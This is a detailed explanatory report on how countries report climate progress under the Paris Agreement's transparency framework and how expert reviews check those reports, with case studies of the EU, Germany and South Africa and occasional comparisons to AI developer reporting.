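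But the FX key is a poor guide to where data are weak. Countries that did not claim flexibility described nearly the same problems as those that did, and 16 countries reported trouble with data availability. A country's use of the key partly reflects how willing it is to declare a weakness.

### Measuring progress towards a target

The second chapter is harder to standardize than the inventory because countries set different kinds of targets. One country promises to cut its total emissions, another to emit less for each unit of economic output, and a third to carry out particular policies. The rules therefore let each country choose its own indicators, which can be numbers, such as net emissions, hectares of new forest or the share of renewable energy, or descriptions. The only requirement is that they be relevant to the NDC.

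A table that tracks only emissions per unit of output can show good progress while a country's total emissions rise. If the economy grows by 50% and emissions grow by 20%, for example, the ratio falls by a fifth. The progress table therefore has a separate row, where applicable, for total emissions within the scope of the NDC, and the inventory gives the national total in any case.

Each indicator has a row, where the country enters the unit, the value at a reference point (often a base year), the value for each year since the NDC took effect, the target level and the target year. In the last column, the country describes its progress by comparing the latest value with the reference point.

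An imaginary country has promised to cut its emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. Its first BTR, in 2024, reports emissions up to 2022. Before its second, in 2026, it replaces a default factor for landfill methane with better national data and finds that it has been underestimating these emissions, especially in the early years. All figures are invented and in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

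| Report | 1990 (base year) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Target for 2030 | Latest year against 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BTR | 200 | 156 | 150 | | | 120 | 25% lower |
| Second BTR, after recalculation | 210 | 161 | 154 | 150 | 147 | 126 | 30% lower |

The country's reported cut grew from 25% to 30% in two years, partly because the method changed. Under the new method, emissions in 2022 were 154 million tonnes against 210 million in 1990, a fall of 26.7%. So 1.7 of the five percentage points come from the recalculation, and the other 3.3 from lower emissions in 2023 and 2024. Readers can work this out because the second report includes a recalculated figure for 2022 as well as a figure for the latest year.

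The rules require a country that changes its method to recalculate its earlier figures, make sure that the change does not create a false trend, and explain both the reasons and the effect. If this country had raised its 1990 figure to 210 but left the old 2022 figure at 150, it could have claimed a fall of 28.6% in its first reporting period.

The target rose too, from 120 to 126 million tonnes, because the country had defined it as a percentage of 1990 emissions. If it had promised a fixed ceiling of 120 million tonnes, that ceiling would have stayed the same and the better data would have made it harder to meet. Technical changes to a reference point should reflect either a correction to the inventory or a gain in accuracy. The country explains these changes on a line in the table on accounting methods.

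A country that trades emission cuts has to make a further adjustment. If it sold 2 million tonnes of reductions to a neighbour, it would add 2 million tonnes back to its own emissions balance so that the two countries could not both count the same cut.

The table does not show whether the country is on course. Readers have to work out for themselves that it has 21 million tonnes left to cut in six years, or 3.5 million a year, the same pace it has kept since 2022. The same chapter must include projections, which in a first BTR run to at least 2040, but the rules bar anyone from using them to assess progress unless the country has chosen a projection as its baseline. A country could publish a forecast that it will miss its target by a wide margin and still report a respectable fall since 1990 in the progress column.

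Once figures for the target year are available, the country restates its target, compares it with the result and enters "yes" or "no" beside "Achievement of NDC", with an explanation. For a 2030 target, this assessment could come as late as the BTR due at the end of 2032.

The chapter also has a table with a row for each policy, where the country gives the policy's aim, its start year, the body in charge, whether it is planned, adopted or implemented, and the emission cuts achieved and expected. The status column separates plans from practice, which most organisations failed to do in the first round of Hiroshima reports. One of the more revealing items in the chapter is a list of any policies the country has dropped since its last report, with an explanation of why, but this list is recommended rather than required.

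### Adaptation and support

The adaptation chapter covers a country's climate risks, its plans for dealing with them and the results. The whole chapter is voluntary, and nearly every item carries the qualifier "as appropriate". It has no common tables, so countries can describe sea walls, drought-resistant crops or early-warning systems however they like. This makes the chapter informative about individual countries but of little use for comparing them.

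Developed countries list their financial support project by project. Each row shows the amount, the recipient, whether the donor has paid the money or only committed it, whether it is a grant or a loan, and whether it is for cutting emissions, adapting to climate change or both. Donors enter a loan's face value and can choose to add its grant equivalent, the part that amounts to a gift. A $100 million loan at close to market rates therefore appears as $100 million of support, even though the recipient will repay it with interest.

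Donors must also explain how they decided which projects counted as climate finance and which money they treated as "new and additional". These explanations make each donor's total easier to understand but do not make it comparable with other donors' totals.

### What practitioners found difficult

In late August 2025, the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement, a network of practitioners, hosted about 80 people from 37 countries and various organisations in Bangkok to discuss their first experience of these rules. Its account of the meeting, *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), was published by the German development agency, GIZ. The account lists points that individual participants raised, and others did not always agree with them. It is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it can't show how common each problem was.

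Participants complained that parts of the rules were ambiguous, and some wanted to know what "to the extent possible" meant for estimating the effects of policies. Some categories also didn't match those in the 2006 IPCC guidelines, which countries must follow. The reporting rules treat agriculture and land use as two sectors, while the guidelines combine them.

The software was another problem. Under UNFCCC decision 5/CMA.3, the secretariat was to finish the electronic reporting tools by June 2024, six months before the first reports were due. If the tools were late, countries could submit their tables equally late. Participants in Bangkok said the tools malfunctioned and were hard to use, and asked for a spreadsheet template they could fill in offline.

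Countries with few old records had trouble with the long run of past figures. One suggestion was to replace the fixed 1990 start with a rolling 20-year period. This would help a small island state with no usable data from the 1990s. It would help the United Kingdom less, because the country has set its 2035 target against 1990 emissions and would still need the older figures.

Tracking NDCs raised more basic questions. A country can have two NDCs in force at once, one with a target for 2030 and another with a target for 2035, and participants said the rules were unclear about which one a BTR should track. They also wanted guidance on changing indicators between reports. If a country switches from total emissions to renewable energy, for instance, its two progress tables cannot be compared, however carefully it completed each one.

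Many developing countries also divide their targets into a part they will meet alone and a part that depends on foreign help. Sri Lanka, for example, has promised to cut emissions by 20.09% compared with business as usual by 2035. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, 8.11 percentage points of that are unconditional and 11.98 depend on international support. If Sri Lanka cuts emissions by 12%, it will have beaten its unconditional target but missed the combined one, and whether it has kept its promise will depend on how much support it received. The progress table has one column for the target level, though countries may explain conditional targets in a box underneath. GIZ records that countries have very little guidance on how to track conditional targets.

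Finance was the least settled area. Participants pointed out that countries have no agreed definition of climate finance, so it is hard to match the amounts donors and recipients report. The gap is wider because donors in developed countries must report and recipients need not. One participant proposed making reporting on support received a "shall" requirement for developing countries. That would produce more complete records, but without a common definition the donors' and recipients' figures still would not match.

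The common format works best where countries had already agreed on what to count. It has worked less well for climate finance, where countries adopted the tables before agreeing on a definition and still have not agreed on one.

Participants also thought that preparing the reports had been useful in itself, much as companies said of the Hiroshima questionnaire. Some governments had set up working groups and shared databases, or had legally required organisations to supply data. Many developing countries published a full inventory document for the first time.

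Governments could fix some of these problems when they review the reporting rules, which they must do by 2028. In *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), C2ES expects the review to draw on experience of reporting, expert review and other countries' questions. The second BTRs are due before then, by 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. By 20 May 2026, the countries that had begun to submit had sent only their emissions inventories.

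## How does the technical expert review work, and what may reviewers not judge?

After a country submits its biennial transparency report, a team of experts checks it against the reporting rules, asks about anything missing and publishes its findings. The experts can tell a country that its report is incomplete or unclear, but not that its climate policy is too weak. The Hiroshima framework for AI developers has no comparable review, and OECD staff don't assess the developers' answers.

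The European Union, which is a party to the Paris Agreement in its own right, had its first review under these rules in Brussels from 17 to 21 February 2025. Only Andorra, Guyana and Panama come before it in the secretariat's list, UNFCCC's *Technical Experts Reviews of Biennial Transparency Reports under the Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2026). The EU shares its NDC with its 27 member states. Lead reviewers, who run the review teams, meet once a year to agree on guidance. In UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025), they decided that only the EU's own review should assess progress towards the shared target, so the 27 teams reviewing member states don't have to repeat the work.

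### One review from start to finish

Governments, and sometimes intergovernmental organisations, nominate experts to a roster. Every expert must complete a training programme before joining a team. Under UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1, the secretariat picks a team whose members can together check each significant sector of the inventory, the country's climate policies and any support it gives to others. It must also balance experts from developed and developing countries, and each team has one lead reviewer from each group. The same team cannot review a country twice in a row. The experts serve as individuals and do not represent the governments that nominated them. The EU's review team included Abdel-Aziz and Araujo Gutierrez, and one listing of its report names six authors.

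The rules set a time limit for almost every step. The last column below applies those limits to the EU. Except for the review week, the dates are the latest the rules would have allowed, not when each step actually happened.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat and country agree on a review week | 14 weeks before it | 11 November 2024 |
| Secretariat puts the team together | 10 weeks before | 9 December 2024 |
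| Team sends its first questions | 4 weeks before | 20 January 2025 |
| Country replies | 2 weeks after each request | 3 February, for questions sent on 20 January |
| Review week | | 17 to 21 February |
| Team gives the country its draft findings | End of the week | 21 February |
| Country receives the draft report | 2 months after the week | 21 April |
| Country comments | 1 month | 21 May |
| Team finishes the report | 1 month | 21 June |

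Developing countries that need more time can take three weeks to answer questions and three months to comment on the draft.

The team can keep asking questions during the review week. The country must make "every reasonable effort" to reply, but this does not quite oblige it to hand over whatever the team wants. If an answer contains sensitive information, the country can mark it as confidential and give its reasons. The experts must then keep it secret, even after the review ends.

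UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025) sets out each finding on the EU in the same order: what the EU reported, what the review team found wrong with it, how the EU explained this during the review week and what the team wants to see next time. For example, the EU had left out the grant equivalent of the money it provided through multilateral channels, and explained that it had decided not to give these figures because they were voluntary. The team responded with an encouragement, the milder kind of finding. The EU had also described the status of some funds as "provided", although the rules offer only "committed" or "disbursed". It explained that it meant disbursed, and the team recommended using the official term. Both findings apply to the EU's next biennial transparency report, so the EU did not have to correct the one under review.

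A country can comment on the draft report but cannot veto it. The review team is collectively responsible for the text and only has to take the comments into account.

The EU findings are dated 12 September 2025, 203 days after the review week ended and 12 weeks later than expected from the limits for the separate steps. Part of the delay may be because the secretariat has to compile and edit each report and has no separate deadline for doing so. The rules also set an overall limit of 12 months from the start of the review. The EU's report met that limit if the review began in November 2024, when the secretariat had to agree on the dates.

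The EU's previous review, under the older UN climate rules, was faster. Experts met in Brussels from 27 February to 3 March 2023, and their report came out four months later, on 3 July (UNFCCC 2023). But the EU had reached its fifth biennial report by then, while the BTR was new to everyone. Reviews under the older rules could also be slow. UNFCCC (2024) lists inventory reviews of Austria and Belarus from the same week of September 2023. Austria's report came out in early January and Belarus's in late March. Cyprus's report, from the same round, had still not appeared by September 2024, at least 11 months after the review.

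### Visits, meetings and desk work

The EU had an in-country review, which is one of four formats.

| Format | How it works | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| In-country | The team visits the country, with its consent | The first BTR; at least two BTRs in ten years, including the one that says whether the country achieved its NDC; or when the previous team recommends it or the country asks |
| Centralised | The team meets in one place and may review several countries | BTRs that don't need a visit; developing countries that need flexibility can also choose it in place of a visit |
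| Desk | The experts work from their own countries | At most once every five years, and not for the first BTR after a new or updated NDC or the one on whether the country achieved it |
| Simplified | The secretariat checks the emissions inventory for completeness and consistency | Years in which a country submits an inventory but no BTR is due |

A simplified review is much quicker than the others. The secretariat should send its draft within six weeks of receiving the inventory and publish the final version within another eight weeks, including time for the country to comment. The next full review follows up on the results.

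Of the 29 reviews in the first half of 2025, 25 were in-country visits and four were centralised, according to UNFCCC's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025). The least developed countries and small island states can also ask one team to review them as a group. The first group review took place in Kigali in May 2026 and covered Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda. Jean (2026), in *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews*, adds that five people from each country received training in the reporting software there.

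### What reviewers may not judge

The reporting rules forbid review teams to:

- make political judgements;
- review whether an NDC is adequate or appropriate, or whether the country chose suitable indicators to track it;
- review whether the country's domestic action is adequate;
- review whether its support for other countries is adequate;
- question a developing country's decision to use flexibility, or the date by which it expects to improve.

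Reviewers can still check some aspects of flexibility. They issue a recommendation if a country has not fully explained its use of a relaxed rule or given a date for improvement. They also check whether the country has stayed within the relaxed rule's limits. For example, a developing country's inventory may end three years before the report, but if it ends four years before, reviewers recommend a more recent one.

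Reviewers also have to consider whether a country is carrying out and achieving its NDC, by comparing its indicators with the target it set for itself. The imaginary country in the previous section had cut its emissions to 30% below their 1990 level by 2024 and was aiming for 40% by 2030. Reviewers could report both figures, but could not say that 40% was too little for such a rich country or that the country ought to close its coal plants sooner.

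Suppose this country also forecasts emissions of 140 million tonnes in 2030, above its target of 126 million. The reviewers can check whether it has explained how it made the forecast, but they may not use the forecast to assess its progress. Some teams found this confusing, because the rules also require projections of key indicators "to determine progress" towards the NDC. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) confirms that the ban applies. On this reading, the phrase identifies which indicators need a projection, not what the projection is for.

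The exception is a projection that serves as the country's baseline. Some countries promise to emit less than they would have under "business as usual", so measuring their progress requires an estimate of those emissions. If the estimate is 50 million tonnes for a given year and the country emits 45 million, it is 10% below its baseline. An inflated baseline would make this result look better than it should, but reviewers may not judge whether the NDC or the country's description of it is adequate.

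Reviewers leave even more to the country when a target is conditional. Sri Lanka, for example, has made over half of its planned cut depend on international support. In their May 2026 conclusions, the lead reviewers said that a review team needs to know the conditions, but that the country itself says whether they were met fully, partly or not at all.

If the country says that the conditions were fully met, the team assesses progress in the usual way. If it says that they were partly met or not met, the team assesses the conditional target only if the country asks it to, and otherwise notes only that progress still depends on the conditions. A country that had received most of the money it asked for could therefore answer "partly" and avoid an assessment. Many countries with conditional targets don't describe the conditions at all. The team then asks about them and recommends that the next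 BTR explain them.

Reviewers would find it hard to check a country's answer anyway, because donors and recipients have no common definition of climate finance. But reviewers also rely on the country's word where they could check more. The Brussels team recommended that the EU identify which of its climate policies had the greatest effect on emissions. Seven months later, the lead reviewers agreed that a country could meet the requirement to identify these policies by stating that all its listed policies qualified, unless there was clear evidence to the contrary.

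### What the limits gain and what they cost

Defenders of these limits usually argue that they secured universal participation. Countries joined the Paris Agreement on the understanding that they would set their own targets. Letting a review team declare a target inadequate would reduce that freedom, and a government that expected a bad verdict might stay out or send less information. Reviewers also need the country's help. They cannot visit without its consent, and they may get some data only by asking for it. During its review, for example, the EU supplied detailed figures on road transport that it had left out of its report.

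Experts would also have no agreed standard for judging a target. The treaty does not say how to measure a country's "highest possible ambition", so two review teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about similar countries. They are much more likely to agree on whether a table is missing from a report.

The detailed list of prohibitions can't explain why most countries joined the treaty, though, because they had already joined when negotiators agreed the list in 2018. The treaty itself had promised a "non-intrusive, non-punitive" system in 2015. The list may help to explain why countries then accepted a single set of reporting rules for developed and developing countries. The treaty has more than 190 parties, and by February 2026 they had submitted 129 first BTRs (Jigme 2026, *Transparency Outlook*). Some of the countries that hadn't submitted one are least developed countries or small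 islands, which report at their own discretion.

The drawback is that a country can set itself an easy target, report on it carefully and come out of the review with few findings. Someone who hears only that experts reviewed the report could mistake this for approval of the country's policies. After a week with the country's data and officials, the reviewers are better placed than most people to judge whether those policies are likely to work, but they are not allowed to. The global stocktake covers the adequacy of all countries' efforts together. Outside researchers can assess individual countries, but they lack the reviewers' access to officials and confidential information.

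The rule on projections seems the hardest to justify. If a government's own forecast shows it will miss its target, a reviewer who pointed this out would not be making a political judgement or questioning the target. The best reason for the rule is probably that governments might publish more optimistic forecasts if they knew reviewers would use them.

Under similar limits, a team reviewing an AI developer could say whether the company had explained its thresholds for severe risk, but not whether those thresholds were too high to keep people safe.

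The reporting rules are due for review by 2028, but the limits on what reviewers may judge may well stay in place. C2ES advises governments to focus on targeted clarifications "without reopening core political debates".

### Experts, money and the backlog

The UN's climate secretariat completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025 with more than 300 experts, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. The 29 reviews in the first half of 2025 involved 225 experts, nearly eight per review. At that rate, the 129 biennial transparency reports submitted by February 2026 would need about 1,000 places on review teams, although some experts serve more than once and group reviews need fewer people per country.

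*Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) described problems with expert review and proposed changes five years before the first BTR review.

Only 88 countries submitted a BTR by the deadline at the end of 2024, and UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025) counts another 22 by the end of September 2025. Even though the reports arrived gradually, experts had reviewed only 50 by the end of 2025, while countries had submitted 129 by February 2026. The secretariat had scheduled over 30 reviews for the first half of 2026, which would have taken the total past 80 if they all went ahead. At 30 reviews every six months, the first round would last until the spring of 2027.

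Limited funding is one reason the reviews can't go much faster. The secretariat relies on supplementary funding, which governments and partners contribute on top of its core budget. The lead reviewers noted "increasing financial constraints" in September 2025, and in May 2026 the secretariat's plans for the rest of that year and for 2027 still depended on supplementary funding. The lead reviewers asked developed countries to keep contributing and to pay for their own experts to take part, so the review depends partly on voluntary payments from governments whose reports it examines.

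Such shortages predate the Paris rules. Under the previous system, experts reviewed 37 countries' inventories in 2022, but the secretariat organised individual reviews of only ten in 2023 because it lacked resources.

The experts' time is also scarce. The lead reviewers asked governments to release experts from their normal duties for the whole process, including preparation before the review week and writing after it. An expert who returns straight to a full-time job after that week may have little time to finish a report.

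The secretariat has looked for savings. According to Jean's account of its planning, the secretariat now gives priority to experts from the same region as the country under review, which cuts travel time and costs. It also holds calls with countries in advance to explain what the review will involve and answer questions. After countries commented on the simplified reviews of 2025, the lead reviewers agreed that in 2027 the secretariat will check only the latest five years of an inventory for inconsistencies. They also asked it to test, if it can find the resources, whether a few AI tools could help assess the written parts of inventories.

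Reviewers also need guidance on the new rules. By June 2025 the secretariat had answered 270 requests for guidance from teams reviewing 32 countries, or more than eight per country (Bubniene and Payo, 2025, *Report back on requests from the first BTR LRs meeting*). This helps keep teams consistent, but some questions remain open. In May 2026 the lead reviewers could not agree on how to consider progress when a single BTR covers more than one NDC, a problem practitioners had also raised in Bangkok.

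The backlog makes the reviews less useful because their recommendations are meant for the next BTR, and the second BTRs are due on 31 December 2026. If other reviews take as long as the EU's, the final report for any country whose review week ended after 11 June 2026 will come out after that deadline. The country's officials can still act on the draft findings, which they receive by the end of the review week, but the public will not be able to compare the second BTR with the experts' advice until the final report is published.

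## What have climate reviews caught?

Climate reviewers have mostly caught missing information and badly explained methods. They have also found wrong numbers, but many of these were errors in copying data between tables, and correcting them did not change what the country could claim about its progress. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol had more power and could replace a country's figure with their own or start a process that ended in sanctions.

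### Five rounds of older reports

The longest record comes from the biennial reports that developed countries sent to the UN before BTRs replaced them. Then, much as now, a recommendation meant that a mandatory item was missing or unclear. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Completeness and Transparency Assessment of Information Reported in Technical Review Reports* (April 2024) counts the recommendations made to the same group of countries in all five rounds. It gives the group's size as 29, but its footnote names only 28, including the EU.

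| Round | Item missing (completeness) | Item unclear (transparency) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 84 | 160 |
| 2 | 68 | 142 | 210 |
| 3 | 49 | 113 | 162 |
| 4 | 34 | 102 | 136 |
| 5 | 41 | 84 | 125 |

By the fifth round, countries received an average of between four and five recommendations each. Their reports had become more complete, except at the end, when recommendations about missing projections doubled from 8 to 16. The most common problem with projections was that countries did not report projected emissions from international shipping and aviation separately.

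Some of the fall probably reflects better reports. The secretariat followed the same countries throughout, so the trend can't come from a change in who was reporting. But the count also depends heavily on the reviewers. In the second round, recommendations about unclear items rose by 69%, which the secretariat attributes largely to new guidance in 2016 that gave review teams an agreed approach to many difficult issues. If new guidance can raise the count that much, other changes in reviewers' habits could lower it without any improvement in the reports.

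Recommendations about unclear items fell by 41% between the second round and the fifth, but the fifth-round figure is the same as the first. The count also weights every recommendation equally, whether a country has omitted a whole set of figures or described one policy vaguely. It covers only countries whose fifth review was already public, and the footnote doesn't mention Australia, Canada or Japan.

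The kinds of problem that recurred are more informative than the totals. In the fifth round, the most frequent were:

- the estimated effect of individual policies on emissions (15 recommendations);
- the description of individual policies (9);
- the description of the country's target, its use of carbon-market units, the channels through which it gave support, and projections for each gas (8 each).

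The first two made up 19% of all recommendations. According to the secretariat, countries struggled in almost every round to estimate the effects of individual policies and to explain how much carbon markets and land use contributed to their targets. These problems remained after five rounds of advice.

The effects of individual policies are hard to estimate because several policies can affect the same emissions. If a government taxes carbon, subsidises wind farms and tightens the rules for coal plants in the same decade, it can measure how far emissions from electricity have fallen, but it can't easily tell how many tonnes to credit to each policy. An AI developer would have the same trouble if a common format required it to report how much each of its safeguards reduced a risk, because it usually applies several at once. It would also have no measured total reduction in risk to divide between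 them.

### Three reviews under the Paris rules

The first reviews of biennial transparency reports found the same weakness, missing estimates of emission cuts. The EU had estimated the expected cuts for only 7 of its 54 listed measures. Germany had entered "NE", for "not estimated", in every cell of the column for cuts achieved by 2020, without explaining why. South Africa had estimated what its main policies had already achieved but gave no expected cuts for any of them.

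The EU told its reviewers that it could not always give a separate estimate for each measure because its measures affect one another. The reviewers still recommended estimates "to the extent possible", and suggested that the EU mark any gaps "NE" (not estimated) and explain them. Germany said it had no consistent way of assessing policies after the event.

Each review report has an addendum that lists the findings one by one. The table shows the number of recommendations in the addenda for the EU and Germany. For South Africa, it combines the addendum's findings on the inventory with the main report's two recommendations on progress.

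| | EU | Germany | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on the emissions inventory | 17 | 10 | 25 |
| Recommendations on progress towards the NDC | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Recommendations on support for other countries | 3 | 5 | Not required to report |
| Total recommendations | 23 | 24 | 27 |
| Days from the end of the review week to the report's date | 203 | 280 | 91 |

The EU also received five encouragements and Germany six. In South Africa's case, three of the findings on the inventory contained only an encouragement.

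These totals are much higher than the older average of between four and five recommendations, but they include the inventory, which the older reviews covered separately. Without the inventory, the EU has six recommendations and Germany 14. The totals are also a poor way to rank countries, because review teams may be examining different kinds of document. South Africa produces its own inventory, while the EU compiles one from the work of 27 member states.

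The time between review and report varies more than the totals. South Africa's report came out three months after its review, and Germany's came out more than nine months after. The UNFCCC issued Costa Rica's report on 28 May 2026, 216 days after the review week in San José.

#### The European Union

Many of the EU's problems came from its member states. In one case, the total for methane from cattle manure did not equal the sum of the figures for dairy and other cattle. The EU explained that trouble with the new reporting software had kept Poland's numbers out of the breakdown. Reviewers recommended that the EU state which countries each figure covers.

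They also noticed that the margin of error for emissions from land use had jumped from 39.9% to 52.7% in a year. Much of the increase arose because Sweden had not reported a margin of error and the EU had filled the gap with the highest average among its members. This made the EU's knowledge of its forests and farmland look much worse than the year before. Someone reading only the published report could not have known this, since the explanation came only when the reviewers asked.

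The software had also disrupted the EU's own checks. The EU had skipped its usual outside review of the inventory because it was short of time and could not generate the tables that the checkers needed. Since the rules only recommend such a review, the experts issued an encouragement.

None of the 28 findings in the UNFCCC's addendum on the EU reports a change to its total emissions. Reviewers found nothing to improve in the information tracking the EU's progress towards its NDC, but they had several complaints about how the EU described its policies.

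#### Germany

Germany blamed about eight of the 30 findings in its review at least partly on the reporting software or problems entering data. In the most striking case, the UNFCCC lists 1,151 consecutive rows on Germany's financial support for other countries in 2022 that lacked the necessary financial details, many with only the project's title filled in. Reviewers also found that about half the policy descriptions in another table were cut off or otherwise incomplete.

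Some findings concerned emissions figures. One of Germany's summary tables gave the wrong total for nitrous oxide from land use, and Germany supplied corrected figures for the gas and the whole sector during the review. The reviewers recommended that Germany make the summary match its detailed inventory, so the mistake seems to have been in the summary alone. Germany had also entered data for one refrigerant gas that made its emission rate appear to be 100% instead of 1%, though the emissions themselves were correct.

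Reviewers can also clear a figure that looks suspicious. To estimate methane from landfills, a country must estimate what fraction of the carbon in buried waste will decompose. The standard IPCC value is 0.5, but Germany had used 0.1 for wood and straw, which cuts the estimated methane from that waste to a fifth. Germany pointed to newer IPCC guidance and to excavations in its own landfills, where wood had hardly decomposed. The reviewers asked Germany to explain its choice more clearly, but did not ask it to change the figure.

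#### South Africa

The South African review raised more serious doubts about the underlying data. The country reported the same amount of fertiliser use for 2020, 2021 and 2022, and had relied on estimates since 2010. Reviewers compared its figures with those of the International Fertilizer Association. The two sets were close for most of the 2000s but differed by 107% for 2021 and 74% for 2022. South Africa promised to look into the association's data for its next inventory.

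Another check found a wrong entry in South Africa's inventory. The text gave an emission factor of 0.002 to 0.003 for nitrous oxide from the dung and urine of grazing animals, but the figures in the table implied 0.018, at least six times as much. South Africa said it had not transferred the data correctly, and it gave the same explanation for two other findings on nitrous oxide.

The potentially most important finding was about emissions from burning fuel. The simpler calculation that countries use as a check came out 19% higher than South Africa's detailed estimate, on average between 2000 and 2020, and the country had not clearly explained the gap. This does not prove that the detailed estimate is too low, but energy accounts for 78.6% of South Africa's emissions excluding land use, so even a small error there could outweigh everything reviewers found in the farm data. Reviewers issued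 only an encouragement about the fuel gap, while UNFCCC records a recommendation, which is stronger, on whether the inventory should include ostriches, because the strength of a finding depends on the wording of the rule rather than the tonnes at stake.

The right to comment on a draft also helped South Africa correct the reviewers, who had thought its inventory left out pigs raised for pork and bacon. South Africa replied that its total for pigs already included them, and in their final recommendation the reviewers asked only for clearer documentation.

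Acting on several of the recommendations in its next report would change South Africa's emissions figures, but without the missing data nobody can tell by how much or, in some cases, whether the figures would rise or fall. The team and the government also agreed on a list of areas where the country needs help, such as collecting data on refrigerant gases. That list may help South Africa more than another recommendation to report data it doesn't have.

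### How reviewers assessed South Africa's progress

South Africa's NDC sets a range of 398 to 510 million tonnes for its emissions in 2025 and 350 to 420 million in 2030. The country counts land use but leaves out natural disturbances such as wildfires. On that basis it emitted 394.3 million tonnes in 2022, and the reviewers concluded that it was "making progress".

Their report contains two calculation errors. UNFCCC puts South Africa's 2022 emissions 29.3% below the top of the 2025 range, but the correct percentage is 22.7%. The reviewers appear to have divided the difference, 115.7 million tonnes, by the country's 2022 emissions instead of by the 510 million tonnes at the top of the range. The same mistake produces 6.5% instead of 6.1% for 2030. Both errors make South Africa's progress look better than it is, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

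Another passage bases the finding of progress on comparing South Africa's 2022 emissions with the level it projects for 2030. The rules forbid this, and the same report states that the team did not use projections. The report's final conclusions instead compare emissions with the top of the target range, which the rules allow.

The table of policies lists emissions savings of only 14.31 thousand tonnes in 2022 for South Africa's main renewable energy programme, roughly what a few thousand cars emit. All the policies with an estimate add up to about 77 thousand tonnes, or 0.02% of the country's emissions. Either the policies had achieved almost nothing or, more likely, the unit is wrong and the figures are in millions of tonnes. The report cites the policies as evidence of progress but does not comment on how small the figures are.

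Correcting these mistakes would not change the conclusion, because the target was so easy to meet. South Africa's emissions were within the 2030 target range eight years early, and could rise by more than 25 million tonnes without exceeding it. According to the review report, slower economic growth had reduced industrial activity and energy use, so policy was not the only reason emissions were low. Reviewers are not allowed to judge whether a target is adequate, and they didn't comment on how much this one would let emissions rise.

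### What the secretariat found across reviews

The secretariat looked for patterns in how countries reported progress towards their NDCs. By September 2025 it had considered eight published review reports and the issues raised in 32 reviews. In *Experience from the first cycle of BTR reviews* (Srivastava, 2025), it reported significant problems with transparency and completeness, but none with accuracy, consistency or comparability, the other three principles of quality in the reporting rules.

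This could mean that countries report their progress accurately, or that reviewers have little to check the reports against. Reviewers can see that a column is empty, but to show that a country overstated an emission cut, they would need another estimate of the same cut, which they rarely have.

UNFCCC's *Report back on requests from the second BTR LRs meeting* (2026) covers later issues that teams and countries had raised, but does not give the number of reviews each one affected. Some issues concern formats. For example, if a country submits its emissions data without the common tables, reviewers should recommend that it use them, but they should not object if it prepared the tables in a spreadsheet instead of the official software.

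Other findings concern the choice of indicators. A country can list as many as it likes, including some with only an indirect link to its target. For example, a country with an emissions target might also report how many solar panels it has installed. Reviewers should assess progress only on the indicators that measure the target directly.

A country could meet its target through a change in method, a problem that remains unsolved. Many countries promise to emit less than a "business as usual" forecast based on their old inventory. They then improve the inventory and recalculate their past emissions, but may leave the forecast unchanged. In this invented example, a country has promised to emit 20% less than forecast in 2030, and a better method lowers all its estimates by 10%. Emissions are in millions of tonnes.

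| | Forecast for 2030 | Emissions in 2030 | Reported cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method for both | 130 | 110 | 15% |
| New method for emissions, old forecast | 130 | 99 | 24% |
| New method for both | 117 | 99 | 15% |

In the second row, the country seems to beat its target, although it has emitted the same amount as in the first. Reviewers might recommend that it update the forecast, but the secretariat's advisory group could not agree on whether the reporting rules give them a basis for that recommendation. The secretariat proposed returning to the question after more reviews of countries with such targets. AI developers could face a similar problem whenever they replace a test for dangerous capabilities but keep the old threshold.

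### When reviewers could change the figures

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a review could change a country's official emissions figure. If a country left out a source or estimated it badly, the expert reviewers first asked for a correction. If the country didn't provide an acceptable one, they could replace its figure with their own estimate, which was called an adjustment.

The experts had to make their adjustment unfavourable to the country. For a year that counted towards the target, they chose a figure at the high end of the plausible range. For the base year they chose a low one, because a target set as a percentage of a lower base allows fewer emissions. A country therefore had a good reason to make the correction itself.

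Reviewers could make adjustments because the IPCC's methods let them calculate substitute estimates. A team reviewing an AI developer could say that the company had not justified its estimate of a risk, but the team would have no standard formula for producing a better one.

Reviewers could also refer an unresolved problem to the protocol's compliance committee, which had an enforcement branch. Greece was the first country that the branch found to be in breach:

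1. In April 2007 experts visited Athens to review Greece's initial report under the protocol. Greece was moving responsibility for its inventory to a different institution, and the team doubted that the new arrangements had the staff and procedures to produce reliable figures on time.
2. Greece did not settle those doubts during the review. At the end of December 2007 the team's report raised a "question of implementation", the formal step that sent a case to the compliance committee. The committee passed it to the enforcement branch.
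3. The branch held a hearing in March 2008 and ruled against Greece in April. It required a plan to fix the problem and suspended Greece from the protocol's carbon-trading schemes.
4. Greece put new arrangements in place, and another expert team examined them later that year. In November 2008 the branch decided that the problem was resolved and lifted the suspension.

The branch punished Greece because the system that produced its emissions figures was unreliable. It had not found that Greece emitted too much, or even that a particular figure was wrong. The sanction also fitted the offence, because countries trading emissions with Greece had to be able to trust its data.

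The branch later suspended the trading rights of Croatia in 2009, Bulgaria in 2010, and Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania in 2011. It eventually restored them for all five. Croatia's case was about how it had calculated its allowed emissions, while the others were mainly about the countries' systems for preparing inventories. A case about Canada's emissions registry ended in 2008 without a ruling against the country.

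Transparency Partnership's *Experiences with the review processes under UNFCC* (2018), a presentation on Germany's reviews, lists both the Kyoto sanctions and the reporting process's "high relevance for national policy development". The UNFCCC still applied the Kyoto review guidelines to the inventory that Germany submitted in 2022.

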